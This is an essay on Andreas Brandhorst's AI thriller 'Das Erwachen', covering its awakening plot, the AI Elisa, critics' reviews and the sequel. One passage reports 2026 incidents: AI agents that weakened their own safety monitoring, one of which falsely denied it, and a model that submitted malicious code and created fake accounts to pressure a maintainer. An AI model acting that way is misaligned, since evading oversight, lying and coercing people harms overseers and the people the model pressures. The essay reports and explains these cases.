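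He has also brought his foundation's preliminary report, which is 1,812 single-spaced pages long. He takes it out of his briefcase, shows it to her and puts it away again. She keeps looking at her watch.

### Does the machine have to wake up?

The story combines four things that people often confuse: computing power, consciousness, a machine's own goals, and control over infrastructure. People can easily imagine each one leading to the next.

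Jeremy thinks a fast enough computer would start to think. Swift is more careful, because he believes the computing power already exists and only the spark is missing. He even expects single computers to become no more than four or five times as powerful over the next twenty or thirty years. He doesn't explain what the spark would be, and there is no agreed theory of consciousness he could have borrowed. Even if consciousness needs a lot of computing power, that power may not be enough to produce it.

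A machine can pursue a goal without being conscious. A chess program gives up a bishop to win the game and blocks whatever its opponent tries, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Winning may be the programmers' goal rather than the program's, but a machine that learns by training can also pick up aims that its developers never chose. Consciousness also doesn't determine what a machine would want, so an awakened network might have no interest in running the world's power stations.

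A machine needs neither consciousness nor goals of its own to control infrastructure. Human saboteurs wreck the hyperloop, and the NSA designed Mephisto to seize other countries' computers on its behalf. In Brandhorst's plot, the virus takes over the computers first, and only then does consciousness grow in the network it has made.

The book already has a capable AI, Elisa, which Swift would dismiss as simulated. Elisa works at the Hawaii office of SCAR, a United Nations force that deals with cyberattacks, and its voice is indistinguishable from a human's. It congratulates the agent Coorain Coogan on a break-in, jokes about a Russian spy and speculates about the spy's motives. Then Coogan's boss confronts him with the exact words he spoke during the break-in, when the rules required silence. Coogan is certain that his two colleagues didn't report him, so Elisa is the obvious suspect.

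Elisa is a good guess, for a 2017 novel, at the AI agents of 2026. Developers train these agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were built deliberately, not woken by accident, but they have still done things their developers didn't want. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The UK AI Security Institute described a worse case the same month in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and the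 institute says that no harm resulted. But malicious code does the same damage whether or not the AI that wrote it is conscious, so people can take precautions without settling that question first.

This is also the main objection to awakening plots in general. Readers learn from them to watch for the moment when a machine becomes self-aware, but a dangerous system may never become self-aware. Critics of science fiction know the problem. In the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*, Hans Esselborn has an essay on the sore points of AI novels, which the subtitle lists as consciousness, reprogramming and world domination. In the same volume, Judith and Christian Vogt ask whether the age of AI began long ago, somewhere between ChatGPT and Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

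The accident can also be criticized as a plot device, because if a mind simply appears in the network, nobody chose to create it or is to blame for it. The researcher quoted by acTVism, by contrast, describes companies that exist to build such a mind. A reader who knew the subject only from *Das Erwachen* might conclude that better firewalls would solve the problem.

Still, the plot works well as fiction, largely because of the awakening. In real life people hand over decisions to software one contract at a time, which is too gradual to hold most readers for 735 pages. The awakening turns this process into a single event, after which the characters suddenly discover how much they depend on machines. Brandhorst also gives the disaster human causes, and most of it would still happen without machine consciousness. An intelligence service builds a weapon in secret, a former employee leaves back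 doors in a company's servers, a hacker is greedy and curious, and somebody in Kenya neglects a firewall.

The Karlsruhe catalogue's reviewer liked this realism but thought it would surprise readers of Brandhorst's space operas, who would not find the ethereal, often elusive elements typical of his earlier books. The reviewer recommended the novel to libraries everywhere and wrote that it makes real what critics have warned about for years, algorithms that outgrow their developers and escape control. That is a fair description of the second half of the plot, but it overlooks Mephisto, which does what its developers wanted until somebody lets it out.

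### Later books and Brandhorst's own views

Piper published the sequel, *Die Eskalation* ("The Escalation"), in 2020. According to Author Wars, it is a paperback original of 634 pages, about a hundred fewer than *Das Erwachen*, and came out as an audiobook at the same time. It opens with a single motto instead of the earlier book's five quotations. Brandhorst mostly returns to space in his later fiction about machine minds, with *Infinitia* (2024) and *Origin* (2025).

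Brandhorst's own views on AI are much harder to establish. Interviews, essays or talks in which he says what he fears, what he hopes for or what he would do about it are difficult to find, and the novels can't replace them. Swift is not clearly his spokesman, even though he repeats the Hawking quotation from the front of the book word for word. Brandhorst also made Swift a lobbyist with a large cheque, and gave Viktoria objections that Swift can't always meet. Neither Jeremy's dream of a world without poverty nor Lucy's question can be taken as Brandhorst's own position.

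The quotations and footnotes are a little closer to his own voice, because no character is speaking. They show that he had read at least Bostrom's fable and wanted readers to know he had not invented the danger. Four of the five people he quotes are worried, which suggests he took the warnings seriously in 2017, though a thriller writer would probably have picked the same four whatever he believed.

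Brandhorst's publisher, Piper, calls *Das Erwachen* a highly topical science thriller in its promotional sample and describes spectacular visions of the future as his trademark. The sample introduces a program that spreads through every badly protected computer it can reach. On the last page, Piper invites readers to enter a competition, open until the end of October 2017, to win a home Wi-Fi system.

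Karl Olsberg, whose real name is Karl von Wendt, is also a German science-fiction novelist, but he has discussed the risk of AI outside his fiction. Heil interviewed him when the success of ChatGPT had made uncontrollable AI a subject for politicians and newspapers. In the interview, Heil calls him an activist, and Olsberg discusses whether AI could get out of control and endanger humanity. Readers can therefore compare Olsberg's arguments with his plots, while Brandhorst's readers have only the plots to go on. Those plots portray AI in different ways, from the watchful machines of *Das Schiff* to the helpful station AI in *Origin*.
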